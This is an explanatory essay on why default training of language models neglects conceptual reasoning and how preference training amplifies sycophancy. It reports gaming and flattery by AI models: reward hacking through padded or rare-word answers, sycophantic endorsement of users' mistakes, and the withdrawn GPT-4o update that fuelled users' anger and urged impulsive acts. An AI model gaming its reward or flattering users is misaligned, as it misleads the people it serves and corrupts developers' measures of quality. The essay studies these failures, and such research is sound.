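# Training AI models in reasoning that ordinary training does not reward, and keeping approval-seeking from degrading it

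## What AI training rewards

Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by looking up, calculating or measuring the answer, so progress has to come from weighing arguments. Most philosophy is conceptual reasoning, as are parts of strategy and of research on making advanced AI safe. Training affects how well large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this kind of reasoning. Training needs some signal that marks one output as better than another, and a program can supply that signal for a sum or a piece of code, but not for an argument in ethics. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and Claude's developer Anthropic, write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and that models are therefore typically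 worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof.

Default training is the training a developer would do anyway to make a model useful and sell it. It has several stages, each with its own source of reward.

### Predicting text and imitating answers

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to continue text. The developer feeds it an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. Pretraining uses a measure of error rather than a reward, but both determine which changes to the model count as improvements. Because the error depends only on how well the model predicts what people wrote, a careful proof and a popular fallacy count equally. The model learns from both and isn't specifically trained to favor the proof.

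A pretrained model also does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a natural continuation of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives this example.

Supervised fine-tuning fixes this through imitation. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers, using the same measure of error as before. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT. The Allen Institute for AI used about a million, most of them written by other models, for its Tülu 3 in 2024. This stage rewards matching the example word by word, so an answer that makes the same case better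 in different words gets no credit for being better. The model also learns the examples' weaknesses along with their strengths. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, says that this stage teaches form and the next one teaches taste.

### Preference training

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most of what people ask an assistant, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and they find this much easier than writing a good one. Preference training therefore has the model write two or more answers to a prompt and a person pick the best. No workforce could judge every answer that training will produce, so the developer uses the collected choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer as a single number. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model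 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Unlike imitation, it applies to complete answers and gives the model information about what to avoid as well as what to copy.

The final number does not directly measure truth. Lambert points out that raters often choose an answer that is not correct, only clearer, safer, or less wrong than the alternatives. The data also omits their reasons, so a rater who chose an answer because it caught a subtle ambiguity leaves the same record as one who chose it because it sounded kind. Mistakes that raters lacked the time or knowledge to notice are not recorded either.

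Another weakness of the usual kind of reward model is that it scores an answer without first working through it in writing. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, argue that this makes it easy to exploit and of limited use on complex reasoning. Lambert describes preference training as mostly a matter of style, with a smaller gain in ability. He does not mean this as a dismissal, since style has a lot to do with whether people can use an answer, but someone who wants better arguments should expect most of the effect to be on style.

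### Training on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, the developer can do without the reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the result is the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term in 2024 and used the method in a short final stage of about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the method famous with its R1 model, which learned through large-scale training of this kind to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

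*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the switch to verifiable rewards as removing a component that a model could game. However, the resulting reward depends only on the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, observes that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning that led to the answer. A model can earn full marks for a solution in which two errors cancel out. If it slips in the final step of a nearly perfect derivation, it earns nothing and gets no indication of where the slip was.

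Checking answers with a program also restricts what a developer can ask, because somebody must already know the answer and it must be in a form the program can compare. Aggarwal and colleagues looked at seven widely used training sets and found that the answers were mostly numbers, multiple-choice options and short pieces of text. They attribute this to convenience and a wish to avoid wrong rewards. Even in mathematics, simple checkers often fail to recognise a correct matrix or inequality, because each can be written in many equivalent ways. They cannot grade an essay on personal identity at all.

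### Grading by a model judge

To extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work, developers have a language model grade the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version from 2022, a model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, and its choice replaces a human rater's. A more recent version gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its criteria can be checked almost mechanically, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts, while others require taste, such as whether it conveys intrigue.

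*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the list of criteria becomes a reward. The judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the answer did well. For a criterion that describes a fault, doing well means avoiding the fault.

This reward omits anything the rubric's author did not think of, and the rest depends on the judge's reading. For example, an answer meets the criterion "deals with the strongest objection" if the judge believes it does. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this strong dependence on the grader as the tradeoff for moving beyond domains where answers can be checked. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges in turn, and the choice of judge alone made the scores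 vary substantially.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while model ratings are consistent but biased. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, whereas a bias pushes the trained model in the same direction every time. The rule probably understates human bias, because people also share preferences, including a preference for being told they are right.

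Developers combine these methods. The last stage of R1's training, for example, used checkable rewards on reasoning problems and preference reward models on general requests.

### Questions without an answer key

The definition of conceptual reasoning used here comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). Roughly, a question is conceptual if there is no realistically accessible true answer to compare with and no widely accepted method of finding one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

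One conceptual question is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. No observation would settle the question, and philosophers do not agree on a procedure that would. The Riemann conjecture, a famous claim about the zeros of a certain function, may be far harder than most questions in ethics, but it is mathematical rather than conceptual because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical can cause cancer is an empirical question. Answering it may take decades of laboratory work and health records, but researchers broadly know what evidence to collect.

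The second property excludes questions that neither research nor argument can help answer, such as what Julius Caesar ate on an ordinary morning in his childhood.

Many practical subjects mix the types. Designing a voting system, for example, raises the mathematical question of whether a list of requirements contradicts itself and the conceptual question of which requirements the system ought to meet.

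Cooper and colleagues argue that training can reward good arguments even when the answers to conceptual questions are out of reach, because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the judge knows what has already come up in the discussion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is serious if her theory is meant to be fully general, but nearly irrelevant if she said at the outset that she was only considering finite cases. Her supporters and opponents can agree on this and still disagree about utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues admit that they cannot easily justify their claim in theory, but they point to historical evidence that both sides of a philosophical dispute often acknowledge the same arguments as important, even though few large disputes have ever ended. Their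 dataset of expert-rated critiques, later named LMCA, puts the idea into practice.

### Correct, sound, persuasive, agreeable

Judging arguments requires some care about what makes one good, because four different things can earn an answer a high mark.

- A correct conclusion is a true one, however the writer got there.
- A sound argument, as the term is used here, has premises and inferences that support its conclusion as strongly as it claims. (Logicians use the word more strictly, for a valid argument with true premises.)
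- A persuasive argument moves its audience's beliefs, whether or not it is right.
- An agreeable answer fits what the user already believes or wants to hear. Sycophancy is the habit of giving such answers at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

One item in the dataset distinguishes all four. It concerns the old philosophical claim that no one can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements purely about what is. A short argument purports to derive one: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true; therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

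Two critiques conclude that the trick fails. According to the first, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. According to the second, the "ought" is in the second premise, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true means saying, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human experts gave the first critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

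Both arguments reach the same conclusion, which is correct if the experts are right, but only one of them is sound. The unsound one still persuades some readers. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. If the user had invented the Aunt Dahlia argument and was proud of it, the agreeable answer would be that the argument works, but that answer is neither correct nor sound.

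None of the training stages rewards sound reasoning itself. A program that checks answers would have given both critiques full marks because both reach the same conclusion. A human rater might prefer whichever critique convinced them or, if the argument was their own, an answer that praised it. A model judge with a rubric could in principle grade the inference itself, but Opus 4 had a detailed rubric when it gave its 0.9.

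### Why a stand-in for quality stops working

Every reward described so far is a proxy for something its designers could not measure directly. These proxies are used because they match real quality most of the time, but training tends to push models toward the cases where they don't.

Suppose a grader recognises good arguments fairly well but mistakenly gives slightly higher scores to longer ones. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some answers score higher because they are better argued and others because they are longer, but the training algorithm receives only the score, so it can't distinguish between them. At first the model may have many bad arguments to correct, and quality rises with the scores. Once those improvements become hard to find, adding another paragraph is still an easy way to raise the score. Scores keep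 rising as the answers fill with padding, and eventually the answers get worse.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted it to measure. A model can do this without intending to cheat. Lambert, who calls the general pattern over-optimisation, gives two examples from preference training. Models have learned to write wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and to repeat rare words that happen to raise the reward model's score. He connects the pattern with the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical relationships tend to break down when people start using them for control.

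The problem differs from memorisation. New questions will expose a student who has memorised last year's answers, but they won't expose one who has worked out the examiner's weaknesses if the same examiner marks the answers.

A better grader narrows the gap, and developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits the damage but can slow learning. Lambert thinks RLHF can never remove the problem entirely, because its reward is a learned approximation. Rewards computed by a program reduce the problem without eliminating it. Verma reports a run in which such a reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma could detect the failure by comparing the reward with accuracy. An argument about utilitarianism has no accuracy figure, and the person or model asked to notice the decline may well share the weaknesses that the training exploited.

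## Why some reasoning skills get less training than others

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". Cooper and colleagues cite this finding when they introduce their index of conceptual reasoning, alongside METR's description of agents as exceptionally strong wherever it is easy to check progress and try many approaches. The contrast isn't exact. METR bases its description of agents' strengths partly on publicly reported anecdotes, and its finding about their weaknesses combines judgement with reliability, so some of the shortfall may be carelessness rather than poor weighing of reasons.

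Researchers have proposed several causes for this unevenness, and the remedy depends on which is responsible. Money could fix a shortage of expert raters, but if the training itself teaches bad habits, more of it would make things worse.

### The cost of expert marks

Cooper and colleagues report in their dataset paper that an expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short critique. The 2025 version of the dataset contains 1,458 ratings, which would have taken about 120 to 365 hours even if every text had been short.

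Reinforcement learning would need marks much faster than this. Suppose a model wrote eight answers to each of 10,000 philosophical prompts and an expert spent ten minutes marking each answer. The marking would take more than 13,000 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work. A program can mark the same number of sums almost immediately. The expert would also have to keep marking, because the model's answers change as it learns.

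Suitable raters are also scarce. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques. To find out how much experts agree, up to six raters marked a sample of 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on an experiment with the same dataset, points out that it costs even more to have experts write out good reasoning for a model to imitate. But the experiment also suggests a way to save expert time, since a few hundred expert-rated critiques were enough to make a mid-sized model clearly better at judging critiques it had not seen. Such a judge can grade answers much faster than experts can, although a model trained on its grades may learn to exploit its mistakes. The cost of expert time is therefore a good explanation of why developers would start with mathematics and code, but it doesn't explain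 as well why they would never move on to arguments.

### What buyers and leaderboards notice

Developers also have a commercial reason to prioritize skills that are easy to check. Customers who buy a coding assistant find out within minutes whether the program runs, but those who ask for advice on strategy may wait years for the outcome, and even then may not know whether a bad result came from the advice or from luck. If two assistants differ only in the quality of their strategic reasoning, few buyers will notice, and fewer will pay extra for the better one.

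The evidence for this cause is indirect, because frontier developers do not publish how they divide their effort between skills. Public benchmarks give some indication, since developers compete on them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software repair and following instructions. None focuses on arguments about contested questions. They chose the ten to study how benchmarks treat uncertainty, so the list isn't a survey of what customers want. They also mention that benchmarks measuring how often models invent facts have struggled to become widely used, which suggests that creating a test for a neglected skill isn't enough to make developers compete on it.

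### Demand from ordinary science

Buyers might still pay for conceptual skill without explicitly asking for it, because ordinary science depends on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about using AI for AI safety research, debated this with a critic who gave an example from biology.

Sources disagree about how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Some give about 1 millisecond and others about 10, and repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. One critic's explanation was that the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between cells. Most of it drifts away, according to the critic, but the sources had attributed its disappearance to reabsorption. Whether or not the critic is right, spotting such a mistake requires asking whether a measurement measures what researchers think it does. An AI that never asked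 this would be a poor biologist, so demand for good AI biologists should create pressure to train the skill.

Carlsmith accepted that the market would reward this kind of thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Biologists could probably test the suggestion about nerve cells too. On this view, market pressure encourages training for much of science and for the parts of AI safety research that resemble it. It encourages less training for work closer to philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, where experiments and proofs help little and people have a worse record of judging one another's ideas.

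The critic doubted that checking works so well even in science. A scientist can usually confirm an AI's claim that an analysis lacks something important, but has no comparable way to confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Rewarding verified insights therefore doesn't ensure that the model raises everything it should. Carlsmith answered that developers face much the same situation when they ask an AI for a better model design and then test its suggestion. He saw no special obstacle for safety research in this unless the AI is deliberately holding ideas back. The critic mostly agreed, and added that if heavy reinforcement learning fails to produce good conceptual work, it will probably fail to produce good science too.

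Another participant suggested that philosophy might lag anyway because a bad philosophical idea can survive indefinitely, whereas in science evidence can pile up until even people with poor judgement have to abandon a bad theory. Supporters of a bad philosophical idea can also rise to positions where they hire others like themselves. This would also make it hard for a developer to know which experts to trust as raters.

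Commercial demand gives developers a reason to train some conceptual skills. How much this helps with philosophy depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems.

### Whether skill carries over from mathematics and code

The dataset paper has some 2025 evidence on this. Many models can "think" before answering, which means writing out a long chain of reasoning as R1 does. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with and without thinking, on how well they ranked critiques of the same position. When a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's overall marks for them, so confusing a 0.9 with a 0.1 gives an error of 0.8, while confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43 gives only 0.02. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had 0.080.

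| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
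| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Every gap is smaller than the margins of error for the individual models, and the average improvement over the ten pairs is about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that models learn to think mainly on mathematics and code, and this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

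The comparison is not a clean test of that guess. For the Claude and Gemini models, the two columns show the same model with extra thinking switched on or off, so its training was the same. These pairs show whether extra thinking helps when the model answers, but not whether training on mathematics and code improved its judgement in general. The Qwen and Mistral pairs consist of separate models. The thinking version did better in three of those four pairs, but the models may differ in other ways. The models without thinking also seem to have written out some reasoning before giving their ratings, so the paper may have compared long reasoning with short reasoning.

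Its ranking of individual models gives more reason to expect transfer. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, in the same week of April 2025. The error was 0.094 for o3 and 0.127 for GPT-4.1, a gap more than twice as large as any in the table. The two models may also differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with and without thinking on RewardBench, a general test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, and found that the models judged better with thinking. The smallest Qwen 3 in Cooper and colleagues' table did slightly worse with thinking. These results are consistent with thinking helping in some subjects and not others, but the tests also differ in other ways.

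Later models do benefit from reasoning when they judge arguments. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned in writing and 0.065 when it had to rate immediately. For the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, the errors were 0.100 and 0.108. But this small test compared some written reasoning with none, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 results or show whether training on mathematics carries over. The dataset's public leaderboard doesn't settle this either, because every model on it runs at maximum thinking settings, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores.

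### Grading that rewards guessing

Training on checkable answers may also teach models to guess when they are unsure, a habit that harms conceptual reasoning. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. A model that admits uncertainty whenever it should will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

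Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues recommend subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, May 2026) described the problem as persisting even in the most advanced models.

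Their 2025 examples are single factual questions, but the best answer to a philosophical question may be that it depends on something the user hasn't specified, that nobody knows, or that the question is confused. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an online essay, raises the possibility that models trained to produce a definite answer will also treat these questions as settled. Its author knew of nobody who had measured this.

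Some evidence supports the factual version of the problem. The essay cites a test in which o3 invented answers to questions about people 33 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for its predecessor, o1. Yet o3 was the better judge of critiques in the dataset paper's ranking, with an error of 0.094 against o1's 0.122, although the margins of error overlap slightly. A model may therefore get worse at admitting ignorance while getting better at judging arguments.

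### The intermediate-checkpoint hypothesis

The checkpoint essay also suggests that heavy training on checkable answers may damage open-ended thinking more broadly. If so, a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the heaviest training of this kind might do better philosophy than the finished model. The essay proposes that developers train a branch from such a checkpoint well and give safety researchers access to it.

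Besides overconfidence, the essay describes two possible kinds of damage. The model may produce a narrower range of ideas, and its prose may become formulaic and so compressed that people struggle to follow it. The author considers the damage to prose less important because a formulaic essay can still contain sound reasoning.

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from mathematics and code. After training on checkable answers, a model is more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. But when researchers allow many attempts at each problem, the model from before this training solves more problems. Suppose the earlier model solves a problem by an unusual method once in twenty attempts. In a hundred attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. If training favours the usual methods strongly enough, the trained model may never use the unusual one. This finding comes from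 particular open models and benchmarks, and other researchers dispute it, reporting that longer and better-controlled training enables models to solve new problems.

Even if the finding holds, a model that uses fewer solution methods in mathematics does not necessarily have fewer ideas in philosophy. Researchers usually measure variety by comparing words and phrasings, which can't distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. Some of the lost variety is bad answers, which are no loss. Training on checkable answers may not be the only cause, because researchers had already described a loss of variety in models trained with RLHF in 2022. Asking a model for several candidate answers, or sampling many times, brings back some of the variety, so training seems to make unusual outputs unlikely rather than impossible.

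The author also says an earlier checkpoint might do worse, because training on checkable answers helps a model keep a long argument coherent, check its steps and combine findings from many papers, all of which research involves. One model might be better at proposing ideas and another at attacking them.

The essay's author found no evaluation that compares checkpoints with different amounts of each kind of training on philosophical work. The results would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers interleave the different kinds of training, and even a model that has had no reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the written reasoning of models that have. The separate Qwen and Mistral models in the thinking comparison are a poor substitute, because they are finished products and their task was to judge critiques rather than come up with ideas. A more direct test could use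 open model families that come in base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions. Philosophers could grade the reasoning in each version's best attempt, including whether it notices a false premise. For example, one of the essay's sample questions is why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not do.

### Neglected, stalled or getting worse

Models' conceptual reasoning is improving on the available benchmarks, even if it gets less training than coding. Scores on the index that Cooper and colleagues built from LMCA and two other benchmarks have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Default training is the most likely source of the gains, because the models are general-purpose.

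The ranking in the 2025 dataset paper also supports this. Newer models were typically better judges than older ones from the same company, and larger models were typically better than smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had considered that newer models might be worse if developers had trained them harder to please users, or if safety training had made them less able to question widely accepted ideas.

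Evidence of decline is limited to particular abilities, such as admitting ignorance about facts or producing varied solutions. However, none of the scores in the index measures how original or varied a model's ideas are, so originality and variety could decline unnoticed while the scores rose.

The claim that some reasoning skills are relatively neglected has better support, from the cost of expert marking and from METR's contrast between models' poor judgement and their strength on problems that are easy to check. Nobody can yet say how large the gap is or whether it is growing, because that would require measuring both kinds of skill on a common scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. A point on that index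 has no fixed equivalent on the conceptual one, so steady rises in both would not show whether conceptual reasoning is keeping pace with coding or falling further behind.

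## How rewarding agreement weakens judgement

Preference training can make a model far more agreeable than the people whose choices it learned from. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning can then amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when this happens.

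### How a small preference grows

A number called β (beta) sets how heavily the usual penalty for drifting from the original model counts against the reward. The training algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. A small β makes distance cheap, so training may move the model a long way. If the algorithm finds the best possible balance, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

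π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in their paper means stronger training.)

The exponential comes from the distance measure, which averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the trained model's answers. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula.

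Suppose the original model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers to some prompt and criticises honestly in the rest, and that each flattering answer earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.85 to 1, so the trained model flatters about 65 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure would be about 40 per cent, and with β at 0.1 about 97 per cent.

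Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning raters' choices into rewards, a reward advantage of 0.5 for the flattering answer means that raters choose it about 62 times in 100. An AI model trained on those rewards could therefore offer honest criticism only 3 times in 100, even though raters chose it 38 times in 100.

The effect also depends on how often the original model flatters. If it does so only 1 per cent of the time, the same advantage with β at 0.25 raises the figure to about 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training amplifies sycophancy very little where the original model is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks. The amplification is probably greater on contested questions, because a model trained on text from both sides can easily write an answer for either.

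Average rewards can also be misleading. Suppose that all honest corrections score 1, while 99 in 100 flattering answers score 0 and the other, which is unusually convincing, scores 3. Corrections score much higher on average, and training with β at 1 reduces flattery from 20 to about 10 per cent of answers. But with β at 0.25, flattery rises to about 88 per cent, nearly all of it the convincing kind. A developer who sees sycophancy fall under gentle training therefore cannot assume that harder training would reduce it further.

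These results assume an ideal optimiser and a reward model with unlimited data. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the percentages illustrate the effect rather than predict what real training will produce.

### What raters reward

The best-known evidence on raters dates from the first years of chat assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

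Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Even a slight preference for flattery, 56 to 44, corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.24 in the formula. With β at 0.25, this would double flattery from 20 to about 40 per cent if the flattering answers lost no reward elsewhere. In practice, an answer that endorses a mistake should lose some reward for being untrue, so the effect of training depends on whether the preference for flattery or for truth is stronger for that prompt.

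Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict on 266 common misconceptions, using the reward model from Claude 2's training. The model scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

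The endorsements were unusually good, because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The crowd workers were also not the people who supposedly held the misconceptions. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to tell a truth from a well-argued falsehood more than they show a wish for approval.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement over correction, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken guess or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average than those that corrected the mistake.

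They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased others. Some sycophancy was present before that reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

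The reward may not favour agreement even when most raters prefer it. Suppose raters compare one flattering answer with ten different corrections. They prefer the flattery to nine of the corrections by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth correction, which is superb, to the flattery by 99 to 1. The reward model uses the logarithms of these odds, and on that scale the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for flattery combined. Excellent corrections in the training data can therefore do much to counter a general preference for agreement.

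Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief in question. This conjecture matters for commercial products, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

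OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode wasn't a controlled experiment, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. How OpenAI's checks failed is better documented. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it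 promised to add one that did.

User trials can't easily catch this problem, because users often like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or illegality. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

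*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises an earlier version of the study and reports that participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. It also describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people's views more extreme and more certain. The same people rated those answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who judged an update by user satisfaction and repeat use would count these results as a success.

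### Evidence that only ever agrees

Agreeing with someone can mislead them even without flattery. Batista and Griffiths studied what happens when an assistant offers true examples chosen to fit what the user already thinks.

One experiment used a version of a classic psychology task in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the AI assistant offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both rules and can't expose the mistake. An example such as 2, 8, 14 would expose it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

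A perfectly rational person can still go wrong if they assume that the assistant picks its examples without regard to their guess. Suppose they consider the two rules equally likely, and that 8, 10, 12 is ten times as probable under the narrow rule, because far fewer triples satisfy it. They should be 91 per cent sure of the narrow rule after one such example and 99 per cent sure after two. Each person grows surer of their guess, but Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, the examples bring beliefs no closer to the truth.

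They tested the prediction on 557 people, who spent three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Among participants who received random triples of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who received the chatbot's default behaviour. The figure was 8.4 per cent when the chatbot was instructed to confirm each guess, and 14.1 per cent when it was instructed to offer triples that contradicted the guess.

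Confidence showed the opposite pattern, rising by 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with the confirming one, but falling by 56.8 points with random triples. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their guesses were wrong.

Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise people's thinking but not which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, twice the share for the default chatbot, although Batista and Griffiths do not report whether the difference is significant. An unhelpful choice of examples may do more harm than praise does.

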